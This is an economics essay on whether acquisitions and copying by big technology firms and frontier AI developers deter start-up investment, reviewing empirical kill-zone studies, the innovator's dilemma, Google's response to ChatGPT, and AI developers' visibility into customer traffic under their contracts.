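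If drugs are a guide, most AI acquisitions would not be made to shut down a competing project. Even with years of warning about rival drugs, buyers acquired projects to shut them down in 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions, and in about a quarter to a third of those that overlapped with their own work. The rate might be higher in AI if merger review is weaker there, or lower if many companies are working on similar products.

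Shutting down a competing project is also easier in the drug industry than in technology. A drug patent covers a particular compound, so a company that buys the patent can stop others from selling that compound until the patent expires. In the drug data, 78% of the inventors went to other companies after the sale, but they couldn't take the compound with them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that technology companies have weaker patent protection and depend more on their staff. If an incumbent buys an AI start-up and closes it, the engineers may build a similar product somewhere else, so the incumbent also has to keep them.

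## Do big technology firms' acquisitions drive investors away from start-ups?

Facebook's finance chief objected to buying Instagram, arguing that another start-up would replace it. That objection fails if the purchase discourages investors from funding the replacement. An incumbent could then hold back many challengers by buying a few, without detecting the rest.

Economists have usually argued that the prospect of a sale to a company like Google encourages founders and their backers. But ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020), a sceptical review by a technology-policy think tank, quotes a House antitrust report in which some investors said they avoid companies that compete even indirectly with dominant firms.

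### How a purchase could put investors off

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, built a model to explain how this could happen. An incumbent platform, such as a social network, faces a newcomer with better technology. Users pay nothing, and advertisers pay for access to them, so a platform with more users is worth more. Users want the platform with the most apps, app designers want the one with the most users, and both groups start out on the incumbent's. The argument then runs as follows:

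1. A designer has to spend money to adapt an app to the newcomer's platform.
2. The designer expects the incumbent to buy the newcomer soon and add its technology to the old platform, where existing apps will work with it at no extra cost.
3. Many designers therefore wait.
4. Users see few apps on the new platform, take this as a sign that it isn't much better, and stay where they are.
5. With few users, the newcomer would earn little on its own, so the incumbent can buy it cheaply.
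6. Investors foresee the low price and don't fund the newcomer.

Suppose the newcomer's better platform is worth 1 a year to every designer, and the designers' costs of adapting are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If they expect a takeover after one year, only the 10% whose costs are below 1 will adapt. If they expect the newcomer to stay independent for five years, half will adapt.

In the example from section 2, the newcomer would earn 35 on its own. If it costs 20 to build, investors will fund it. If the designers' waiting cuts those earnings to 15 and the incumbent pays no more than that, the investors lose 5. They would then fund it only if the founders could bargain for a price of at least 20.

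Founders can't easily solve this problem by promising never to sell. Once the company exists, the efficiency effect makes selling the most profitable choice, so nobody believes the promise. Paying designers to adapt doesn't work well either, because users could then no longer treat a large number of apps as a sign of quality.

The key factor in this model is how long people expect the newcomer to stay independent. Kamepalli and colleagues link this to how quickly the authorities approve mergers. AI that found newcomers sooner could also shorten that period, if finding them takes longer than getting approval. The effect could begin before the software had found anyone, because designers and investors need only believe that the incumbent will move quickly.

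The model also applies to copying. In an ordinary market, a newcomer can still make some sales after the incumbent copies its product. On a platform, users have no reason to leave if the incumbent offers the same features and more apps. Kamepalli and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Android apps by Wen Wen and Feng Zhu, which found that as the threat of entry by Google grew, developers put less effort into the affected apps, raised their prices and moved their work elsewhere. Investors in a copied start-up may get nothing back, whereas a sale at a low price returns some of their money. Cheaper copying could therefore deter them more than acquisitions do.

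This argument depends on network effects and switching costs, so it hardly applies to accounting software that a business can use well on its own. It also doesn't imply that governments should ban these mergers, because a ban would make many users wait for the better technology. Kamepalli and colleagues generally prefer delaying mergers and requiring platforms to connect with one another, as the American government once required of telephone companies.

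### The evidence from nine purchases

To test whether investment falls, Kamepalli and colleagues studied all nine software companies that Google or Facebook bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2016. Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google bought YouTube, DoubleClick, AdMob, Postini, ITA Software, Waze and Apigee.

The data company PitchBook scores how similar companies are by comparing their business descriptions. The researchers counted start-ups that scored at least 80% against one of the nine as its neighbours. They added up early-stage investment in the neighbours for each year from three years before the purchase to three years after, then divided each total by all venture investment in software that year, so that a general boom or slump would not distort the result.

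The neighbours' share of investment fell by more than 40% on average in the three years after the purchase, and their share of deals fell by more than 20%. For comparison, the researchers looked at 178 software companies that other buyers acquired for more than $500 million. Investment in those companies' neighbours grew by more than 40% over the next three years, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Rajan and Zingales teach.

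In the February 2021 version of *Kill Zone*, a regression shows that investment also fell after other buyers' purchases, though only about a third as much as after Google's and Facebook's. This can be true even if investment rose from its level in the year of purchase. Investment near the other buyers' targets fell steeply before the purchase and recovered afterwards, so it could be above its level in that year but still below its average for the earlier years.

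Investment in start-ups similar to those Google and Facebook bought was already falling before the acquisitions, so some of the later drop may have happened anyway. Nine cases are also very few, and they are not fully independent. For example, the three years after Facebook bought Instagram include its purchase of WhatsApp. Kamepalli and colleagues also classify four of the nine companies, including DoubleClick, as complements to Google's business rather than substitutes.

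Another explanation is that founders created the neighbouring start-ups to sell them to Google or Facebook. Once one of those firms had bought a start-up, the others lost their most likely buyer. To test this, the researchers looked at start-ups that scored between 75% and 85%, which were less likely to be direct alternatives, and again found a large fall. But this group overlaps with the original one, so the test doesn't rule the explanation out. In the 2021 version, the researchers call their evidence limited and say it would be premature to base antitrust policy on it.

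### Larger studies that find a fall

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, used Crunchbase data from 2003 to 2021 on 742 narrow product markets, such as casual games and console games. They compared what happened in markets after Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM or Microsoft first bought a company there with what happened in markets where none of the six had bought anything, matched by industry and recent growth in the number of firms.

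They report that over the first five years, the rate at which new firms appeared fell by more than 20% relative to the control group in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding fell by 56% in the European markets and also fell substantially in the American ones.

The American results leave some doubt about the cause. The markets that the giants entered had attracted far more funding than the control group, but that lead was already shrinking before the first purchase. In the sample that follows the same markets throughout, it shrank about as fast in the three years before the purchase as in the five years after. The giants may tend to enter markets when a boom is ending. Koski and colleagues consider this unlikely across so many technologies and years, and they interpret the two groups' trends before the purchases as parallel.

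They do accept that investors may have lost interest because the most likely buyer had already bought a company. In that case, the next challenger gets less money even though investors aren't afraid of the incumbent.

Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, studied several hundred acquisitions by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft and also found a clear negative effect on venture investment. The effect weakened over time, which they attribute to the five companies' products becoming more alike, so that the companies competed more with each other. WU, Szücs's university in Vienna, says in its profile *Florian Szücs* that the acquisitions reduced venture funding and patenting until around 2010.

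### Studies that find a rise

Prado (2021), in *Kill Zones*, analysed more than 32,000 venture deals and almost 400 acquisitions by the same five companies between 2010 and 2020. He divided the technology industry into more than 170 segments. In the four quarters after a purchase, American start-ups in the acquired company's segment raised 30.7% more on average. European start-ups raised 32.1% more in the first quarter after a purchase. The increases lasted only a few months.

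Prado published a version with Johannes Bauer in a journal in 2022. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) presents it as evidence that these acquisitions encourage investment, but a rise in investment that disappears within months is weak support for that claim.

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, argue that an acquisition shows other investors that an area is worth entering. They started with American start-ups acquired by any kind of buyer between 2014 and 2016. They then used software to compare business descriptions and find the start-ups closest to each acquired one. The control group was the areas around similar start-ups that had stayed independent, excluding areas too close to an acquisition.

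In one study, venture investment near 750 acquired start-ups roughly tripled relative to a control group. The chance that a new start-up nearby would raise a round in a given year rose by about 7 percentage points. The effect was smaller in areas that were already crowded and larger where investors had been more active.

The five technology giants made only 27 of the 750 purchases. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between these and the others, but their estimate is too imprecise to show whether the giants create a kill zone. It is consistent with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to more than a thirtyfold rise. The researchers disclose that Jin spent a year working at Amazon and that Jin and Wagman have consulted for some of the companies in the data.

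### Whether investors come back for a second round

A start-up that raises a first round of funding can still fail because nobody funds the second. *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats*, a 2024 paper from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, studied this risk among American information-technology start-ups funded between 2005 and 2018. It counted a start-up as entering a giant's territory if its description was among the 10% most similar to the giant's description of its own products. The comparison group was start-ups that entered the territory of Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Oracle or Salesforce, by the same measure.

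From 2012 to 2015, the chance of a second funding round fell by 7 percentage points for start-ups near the technology giants and rose by 5.7 points for those near the comparison firms, a gap of about 13 points. The main test left out Facebook, which went public only in 2012. Start-ups near the giants were also 14 percentage points more likely to become defunct or inactive.

The gap disappeared from 2016 to 2018. The researchers suggest that the large technology firms may have behaved more carefully once regulators and journalists were watching them. But the researchers chose 2012 to 2015 partly because of well-known cases from those years, such as Facebook's copying of Snap, and then confirmed the choice with year-by-year results. Selecting the period this way makes a chance finding more likely.

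The gap was wide in industries with strong network effects and small elsewhere, as the kill-zone model predicts. The paper also reports that the effect was concentrated among start-ups without patents, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated effect was nearly as large for start-ups with patents, but that group was much smaller and the estimate was not statistically significant.

The paper found no evidence that the giants' acquisitions reduced the number of new entrants. Start-ups with a lower chance of survival may still attract investors if success pays more. Where the researchers could find a price, the giants paid an average of $1.75 billion for a start-up, while other technology firms paid $198 million.

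### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Purchases | What counts as nearby | Compared with | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamepalli and colleagues | 9 by Google and Facebook | Description at least 80% similar | 178 purchases by others | 3 years after | Investment down over 40% |
| Koski and colleagues | First purchase in each market by six giants | Same product market, out of 742 | Matched markets with no purchase | 5 to 10 years after | Entry down over 20%, EU funding down 56% |
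| Prado | Almost 400 by five giants | Same segment, out of more than 170 | Other segments | Up to a year after | Funding up 30.7% in the US and 32.1% in Europe, then fading |
| Jin and colleagues | 750 by all buyers, 27 by the giants | Similar description | Areas around independent start-ups | 6 years after | Investment roughly tripled |
| *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* | None needed | Top 10% for similarity to a giant | Start-ups near five other large firms | First rounds in 2012–2015 | Second round 13 points less likely |

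A broad definition of "nearby" can hide a fall in funding among close rivals. Suppose 100 start-ups in a segment raise equal amounts, and five of them offer much the same product as one that Google buys. If funding for those five halves and the other 95 raise 5% more, the segment's total rises by about 2%. Prado would then find that funding rose, while Kamepalli and colleagues would find that it fell.

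This doesn't explain the results of Jin and colleagues, who also studied narrow areas, with about 29 funded start-ups each. The buyer's identity is a more likely reason. A purchase by Cisco or a private equity fund shows investors that someone will pay for this kind of company, without suggesting that a platform with a billion users is about to enter the market. Private equity purchases had the largest positive effect in the Jin data.

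The length of a study also affects what it finds. If an acquisition raised funding by 30% for one year and then lowered it by 20% for four, a study of the first year would find a 30% rise, though total funding over the five years would be 10% lower. In the European data of Koski and colleagues, funding fell clearly below the control group's only from about the sixth year, and Prado's study would have missed a fall that late.

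The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. Koski and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both measure funding in logarithms, which can't represent zero. The first team entered $1,000 for a market with no funding, and the second added $1 to every figure. A market that goes from nothing to a single $1 million round therefore counts as a thousandfold increase in the first study and a millionfold increase in the second. Both studies' percentages depend heavily on how many small markets get any funding, and less on the total amount invested.

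The studies agree most closely that purchases by the largest platforms probably reduced funding for close substitutes in markets with strong network effects, at least in some years. Little evidence supports the broader claim that acquisitions by big companies generally deter investors. Removing the option to sell could also do harm. Jin and colleagues cite Luise Eisfeld's model of business software, in which a ban on buying start-ups would cut the number of new ones by 8% to 20%.

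### Venture funding in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI developers are now in a position similar to that of Google and Facebook in those studies, and investors are putting more money into AI than ever. American start-ups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures that the venture industry's trade association publishes with PitchBook (NVCA, 2026). That was about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7% of the money, up from the 65% that PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reported for 2025.

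Global venture funding reached a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). Almost two-thirds of the world total went to AI in the third quarter, according to Crunchbase figures reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

A few companies account for much of this. In the first quarter of 2026, American start-ups raised $267.2 billion, of which OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion (GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026)). These three frontier developers took 64% of the quarter's money, and their rounds that quarter make up a third of the nine-month total. Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and the data company Databricks raised another $23 billion between them, leaving about $72 billion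 for everyone else.

Companies outside AI received a much smaller share but not obviously less money. Their 17.3% of the nine-month total is about $89 billion, an annual rate of roughly $119 billion. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that the $412.7 billion raised in the first half of 2026 was nearly 30% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $320 billion. With 65% going to AI, other companies would have received about $112 billion that year. These rough figures suggest that most of the money for AI was new to venture capital rather than diverted from other start-ups.

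The number of companies raising venture money for the first time is a more direct measure of new entry. According to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, it fell from 5,722 in 2021 to 4,679 in 2024, which is still higher than in any year from 2015 to 2020. The fall began in 2022, when interest rates were rising, so the fall is hard to attribute to fear of AI developers.

Investors also seem keen on young AI companies. A quarterly index in PitchBook-NVCA (2026) shows that conditions for raising early-stage money in early 2026 favoured start-ups much more in AI than in other fields. Investors would probably not offer AI founders such good terms if they expected frontier developers to copy or buy every promising AI product. But an average for all of AI could hide a kill zone around particular products, because it combines start-ups that compete directly with OpenAI with others that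 use its models to read medical scans or design chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence against a general kill zone. Both compete with Google, one of the world's richest incumbents, and investors gave them $152 billion in a single quarter. However, both also had partnerships with other incumbents, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, so their success is weaker evidence about the prospects of a challenger without such a partner.

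### What funding figures can tell us about fear

Funding for a product might fall after a frontier developer enters its market even if investors do not fear what the developer will do to its rivals. Suppose a developer releases a legal research tool, and investors stop backing start-ups with similar tools. The investors may expect the developer to copy any new feature or cut off access to its models. Or they may think that its tool is better and cheaper, so a rival would earn too little. In the second case, they are responding to ordinary competition, and the developer did not need to detect any rivals.

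A rise in funding would be just as ambiguous. Developers tend to enter markets that are already growing, where investment would have risen anyway, perhaps by more than it did. A useful test would compare funding for legal-research start-ups with funding for similar start-ups in a field the developer had not entered, before and after the release. It would also have to include second funding rounds, because investors might keep funding new ideas but drop those that came too close to the developer's product.

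Funding can also stay high while start-ups change what they make. Kamepalli and colleagues cite a theory by Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp in which start-ups favour inventions that help the market leader extend its lead, because the leader will pay most for them. If the theory holds for AI, founders building add-ons for a frontier developer's model would raise plenty of money, and the developer would face fewer challengers.

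The concentration of venture funds makes the figures harder still to interpret. Funds of at least $500 million raised 78.1% of the new money committed to American venture funds in the first nine months of 2026, although they were only 6% of the funds. First-time funds raised about 4.5%. A challenger turned down by the large funds therefore has fewer other sources of funding. A large fund that already owns part of a frontier developer also has a reason to refuse the developer's direct rivals, and in the data those refusals would look the same as refusals made for fear that the developer will copy the rivals.

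## Do incumbents lose because they see rivals late or because they act late?

Noticing a rival early helps an incumbent only if it also responds in time. Facebook knew early how much time TikTok was taking from its apps but was slow to release a successful copy. If incumbents usually know about the rivals that overtake them, then they lose mainly because they respond slowly, and software that spots rivals sooner doesn't fix that.

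### The innovator's dilemma

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) asked why well-run firms fail when technology changes. He studied makers of hard disk drives because generations of drives came and went quickly, much as geneticists study fruit flies for their short lives.

*The Other Disruption* (Harvard Business Review, 2016) summarizes the pattern Christensen described. A newcomer launches a product that appeals only to a niche and may do worse on the usual measures. Most customers reject it at first, but it improves quickly on the things they care about, and they start to switch. An incumbent that listens to its best customers therefore has a good reason to ignore the product for years, even if it knows all about the newcomer. Detection software that relied on customers' opinions would make the same mistake.

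Disk drives shrank from 14 inches to 2.5 inches over five generations. Only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next size, and they did so about two years later than the newcomers. The established makers could see the next size coming, because companies across the industry shared a view of where the technology was heading.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured why they were slow, using the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Igami's 2013 draft sets out the method:

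1. From prices and sales, Igami estimated how readily buyers would swap one size for the other. This shows how many old sales a maker would lose by selling the new drives.
2. Igami then calculated what each firm would earn with any given number of competitors.
3. Finally, Igami found the costs of adopting the new size that best explained what the firms did each year.

Igami then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. To remove the fear of losing existing sales, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. The table gives the average gap between the shares of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new size.

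| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No fear of losing existing sales | 5.3 |
| No wish to get in before rivals | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage for incumbents | 51.7 |

The published version concludes that the fear of losing existing sales, the replacement effect, explains at least 57% of the gap. Incumbents also wanted to get in before their rivals, and would have been even slower without that motive. The estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms were making the new drives and a thirteenth would have earned too little, so an incumbent that waited too long often had no reason left to adopt.

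Igami's model assumes that firms correctly anticipate how the industry will develop. The simulated incumbents are slow even though nobody surprises them, so late detection isn't needed to explain the delay. For the same reason, the model can't show how much surprise added to the delay in real life.

Motive explains only part of why incumbents lose. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, but their research on radical innovations was significantly less productive. According to AcaWiki's summary, all the innovations were incremental in the economic sense, but some required firms to change how they worked more than others did. Incumbents also spent heavily on the innovations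 that required more change, but got less for their money.

Igami's estimates are consistent with this, although adopting the new drives cost incumbents 1.99 and newcomers 4.60. The newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, and a firm could recover 4.00 by selling its business. Subtracting that leaves 0.60 for the innovation itself, less than a third of what incumbents paid. Igami accepts that newcomers may have been better at innovating.

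An earlier study of the same aligner industry, Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990), gives detection a larger role. An architectural innovation changes how a product's parts fit together but leaves the parts mostly unchanged. Incumbents build their knowledge of the old arrangement into how they organize work, so they struggle to recognize when that knowledge is out of date. Such a firm may know that a rival exists and still misjudge why the rival's product is better. AI that took the product apart and explained why it was better could help the firm more than AI that found the rival a year sooner.

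### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the technology behind ChatGPT, so the company didn't have to detect it. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Brin (2025) says the company didn't take the transformer paper seriously enough, invested too little in computing power, and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI went ahead, partly with researchers who had left Google.

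When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had kept from the public. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". 9to5Google (2022) reports that Dean also thought ChatGPT's conversational approach met a real need.

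Google had therefore known for years what the technology could do, but it may not have known how much people wanted it until a rival released it. Software that scanned the market for start-ups would have identified the rival, which employed former Google researchers, but it would not have revealed the demand.

Google also had sales to protect. Fortune (2023) contrasted it with Microsoft, which could add OpenAI's tools to the workplace software it sells. Google depended largely on search advertising, so its gain from chatbots was less clear, and wrong answers would make its search engine look bad. Brin blamed fear of errors and low investment, not lost advertising, so it is an inference that the replacement effect applied here. But fear of damaging a reputation has much the same effect, since a start-up with few customers has little reputation to lose.

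Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT caught Google off guard, and that by 2023 Brin was back in the office three or four times a week. In February 2023, Google demonstrated its first response, a chatbot called Bard, and employees called the demonstration "demoralizing." Mollman (2023) reports that when staff questioned executives about it in March, the executives said Bard was a companion, separate from search. That distinction would also have protected the search business.

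Google then caught up. Brin credits its long investment in neural networks, its own AI chips and its data centres, which few other incumbents have. By September 2025 tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, but no existing rival had taken market share in search from Google. Google's delay let OpenAI grow too large to buy cheaply or ignore, but Google had not yet lost the search business it was protecting.

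### Would AI make large firms faster?

If incumbents lose because they act late, AI might help them respond faster. L Rudolf L, who described Google cloning every successful software start-up, also makes this argument. A large company could use AI workers in place of scarce talent, and AI managers might remove much of its bureaucracy by passing on information that people lose between departments.

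These changes would help with the poor execution Henderson found. An incumbent could staff a new project with AI workers who had no habits from the old product. Kaplan and Henderson note in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* that established firms are already commonly advised to set up an isolated unit with its own processes and incentives. AI would make such a unit cheaper to create. However, the new unit in Igami's simulation was a separate firm that could take the old product's sales without anyone's approval. A real unit would report to executives who are also responsible for the old product.

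Cheap copying doesn't remove that problem. The copying example in section 2 assumed that the copy took nothing from the incumbent's existing sales. Suppose instead that an incumbent earns 100 from its current product, and that launching the new one would cut its total to 80 because customers would switch to a product that earns less. If a start-up succeeds with the new product first, the incumbent is left with 35.

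If the copy costs nothing to build and keeps the start-up out, launching it gives the incumbent 80 for certain. Waiting gives it 100 if the start-up fails and 35 if it succeeds, so launching is better only if the start-up's chance of success is above 31%. If the copy costs 4, the threshold is 37%, so making copying free lowers it by only six points. In section 3, about one flagged start-up in 13 succeeded, even when the incumbent knew exactly which start-ups were in its market, so an incumbent with that warning should still wait even if copying is free.

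Being able to copy quickly can even make waiting more attractive. If a copy launched after the start-up's success would still work half the time, the incumbent should wait until the start-up's chance of success reached 47%. If a late copy always worked, the incumbent should wait until the start-up had succeeded. It would then remain the market leader without any help from early detection.

An incumbent that buys the start-up and shelves the product avoids this problem because it keeps its 100. The fear of losing existing sales is therefore a good objection to the cloning scenario but a poor one to killer acquisitions. That fear also doesn't apply to every incumbent. Microsoft had far less search advertising to lose than Google, so it could back OpenAI's product. A large company from a neighbouring market may be the one that uses AI to copy quickly, in which case one giant would replace another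 as market leader.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will remove organizational delays soon. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their tests, for example, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

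Copying fits the first kind of task fairly well, since a company can check whether its version does what the original does. Deciding whether to undercut its own best product is an open-ended judgment with no such test. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, large firms would get better at building copies before they got better at deciding to release them. Their post sets out a research programme and offers little direct evidence about competition between firms. Still, organizational change should be a smaller obstacle for a start-up, which has no established organization to change.

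### Leaving strategy to AI

A bolder answer is to let AI make the strategic decisions too. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, models a market in which every firm does this. Each firm's AI picks a business model from a very large list, predicts the results, observes what happens and updates its predictions. It learns only about the business models it has tried.

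The paper's example has two firms that sell the same product. If both keep output low, each earns about 1,013. A firm that raised its output while the other didn't would earn 1,125. But each firm's AI starts out expecting 778 from higher output and 837 from low output, so it chooses low output. The resulting profits reinforce that choice, so the AI never tries higher output and never corrects its estimate. Both firms benefit from the mistake, since each would earn only 900 if both raised output.

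More generally, the paper proves that such a market settles down. Each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly, yet better business models may remain untried. A manager can restart the search by adding a new kind of business model to the AI's list, but this costs money and disrupts a profitable arrangement. In the model, it never pays unless the manager thinks the market is more likely than not to return to high profits afterwards. Managers have less reason to interfere when the incumbents are making more money.

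This is the innovator's dilemma with software in place of complacent managers. The paper suggests that newcomers could succeed with business models the incumbents' AI does not consider, though it leaves open whether the AI might learn to deter them. Its argument is mathematical, with no data from real firms, and it assumes that only people can add new business models to the list the AI considers. It also leaves out AI that studies other companies. Software that tracked start-ups would give an incumbent evidence about business models it had never tried, so early detection could weaken this kind of lock-in if managers were willing to disrupt their own business.

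### Cheap copying against cheap entry

AI that lets an incumbent copy a product cheaply also lets a start-up build one cheaply. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) expects AI to encourage new businesses but also to increase market concentration, because AI systems cost a lot to develop, cost little to run for each additional user, and improve with use. These economies of scale apply more to companies that make models than to start-ups that rent them. The essay has no data on which effect is larger.

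In section 2, the start-up's product cost 20 to build and earned 35. If a copy by the incumbent would leave the start-up with nothing, the founders should go ahead only if the chance of being copied is below 43%. If AI cuts the cost of building to 5, that threshold rises to 86%. Cheaper entry can therefore offset a good deal of extra copying, but not an incumbent that copies everything.

Copying everything also gets harder to justify as start-ups multiply. At a cost of 1 per copy, the incumbent in section 2 could profitably copy every start-up with a 2% chance of success, because each copy saved it 1.3 on average. If cheap tools doubled the number of start-ups without adding any successes, each would have a 1% chance, and a copy would save only 0.65, less than its cost. The incumbent would then need to choose which start-ups to copy, so early detection would be useful again. Copying also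 costs more than writing the code, because a company has to support each product it sells and answer for its mistakes, as Dean's remark about reputation suggests.

Official counts don't settle which effect is stronger. Applications to start a business in the United States rose by almost half between 2019 and 2024, but that period starts three years before ChatGPT and spans the pandemic. An application is also not yet a business, and most new businesses don't threaten any incumbent. The number of start-ups raising venture money for the first time, a better measure of possible challengers, fell after 2021. Very small teams aren't evidence of a change either, since WhatsApp already had one when Facebook bought it. Evidence that AI favours newcomers would have to show more start-ups keeping their customers after a large firm had copied them.

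The balance will also differ between industries. A software company can release a copy through a product its customers already use, but a manufacturer with factories designed around the old method can't do that. A newcomer that used AI and robots to produce differently would therefore have more time.

What a start-up keeps after an incumbent copies it depends partly on distribution. If the start-up in the example kept a fifth of its customers, it would earn 7, enough to cover a development cost of 5 even if copying were certain, but not a cost of 20. It would keep less if the incumbent's copy reached everyone on the first day. Google's search business shows how much distribution can matter. In its opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounts its finding that Google had maintained its search monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements.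 Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes the resulting six-year order as an attempt to open up the advantages in distribution and scale that Google gained from these agreements. If chatbot makers can reach users on the same terms as Google, Google will lose more by responding late next time.

Customer lock-in protects whichever firm already has the customers. When moving accounts, files and staff habits to a new product takes months, an incumbent's customers stay while it copies a start-up's product. Lock-in also helps a start-up keep the customers it has already won. AI agents that could move a company's records overnight would make it easier for start-ups to take customers and for incumbents to win them back. The advantage would then go to the firm with the better product or the stronger brand.

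Access to the best AI models may matter more than how early incumbents see rivals or how soon they act. If every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, cheaper engineering gives incumbents no advantage in copying. But if results improve with the amount of computing a firm can buy, or if developers keep their strongest models for themselves and a few partners, start-ups will have weaker tools than the firms copying them. In that case, the companies that decide who gets which model would have more influence over which challengers survive than any incumbent that only watches the market.

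## What can frontier AI developers see of their customers and rivals?

The companies that supply AI models also get an unusual view of the market, because the start-ups that build on those models send them a steady stream of requests. For example, a start-up that sells a legal research tool built on Anthropic's model, Claude, pays Anthropic by the amount of text the model processes and generates. Anthropic therefore knows how much the start-up uses Claude and how quickly that use is growing.

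### What a customer's traffic reveals

A developer can learn several things about the businesses that build on its models:

- It knows the volume, timing and growth of each customer's requests, because it charges for them.
- It receives the prompts and produces the outputs. These include the start-up's own instructions to the model and the documents its users upload, which can reveal how the product works. Staff can study them later only if the developer keeps them.
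- It can sort requests from many customers into clusters, such as drafting contracts or fixing software bugs, and see which clusters are growing.
- It holds account details, such as payment methods and network addresses, which help it work out who is behind an account.

A frontier AI developer receives its customers' prompts as part of the service, whereas Facebook had to build interception software to see what people did inside Snapchat.

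A developer can see a customer's growth from its bills alone. For example, a start-up's monthly payments might rise from $20,000 to $160,000 in six months. In section 3's made-up example, knowing about growth like this raised the share of correct flags from 7.4% to about 62%. Billing records could therefore give the developer the private signal that makes start-ups cheap to buy.

The bill can also be a misleading guide to a customer's total AI use. Suppose a start-up sends 80% of its requests to one developer, then cuts that share to 40% while its total requests grow by half. The developer sees the start-up's requests fall by 25%. It sees no requests from a start-up that uses only a competitor's model or runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

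OpenAI and Anthropic already analyse business use on a large scale. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations by task and job title, then compared them with the organizations' financial results. Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude.

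Anthropic published its method for such analysis, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Claude summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the rest for private information.

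Anthropic's analysts see groups of conversations without reading the conversations. Each group must include a minimum number of accounts, which guards against the weakness in Amazon's rules on seller data, where one company's sales made up nearly all of a product's "total".

Clio hides people's identities but is meant to show what they are doing. A developer deciding which product to build next may need to know only that contract review is growing quickly. Clio would therefore protect a legal start-up's documents and identity but still reveal that its market is attractive.

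### What the contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means the inputs that the customer and its users submit and the outputs they receive in response. The terms also make this content confidential. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and may share it only with people who need to know it. Reading a start-up's prompts to plan a competing product would be hard to reconcile with these confidentiality terms, even if Anthropic did not train models on the prompts.

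OpenAI makes a similar promise in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which lets it use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. The current agreement is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes the same wording from OpenAI's agreement.

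Customers can give up some of this protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to train models on the data customers submit if they turn on a setting for the Development Partner Program.

Neither company defines "train models" or "develop or improve". The promises cover what customers send and receive, so they don't clearly cover how many requests a customer makes, or when. Anthropic's confidentiality clause might protect these figures, since it covers information that a party "would reasonably understand to be confidential". But Anthropic needs them for its own accounts.

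OpenAI offers the US government a stricter agreement that also rules out using customer content "to train any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage", with exceptions such as training a model solely for the customer. Other businesses have to rely on the list of permitted uses to prevent this.

Chavez, who runs a privacy-software company, writes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its features. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains no such right. Its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers only personal data and provides for de-identified processing where the customer permits or requests it.

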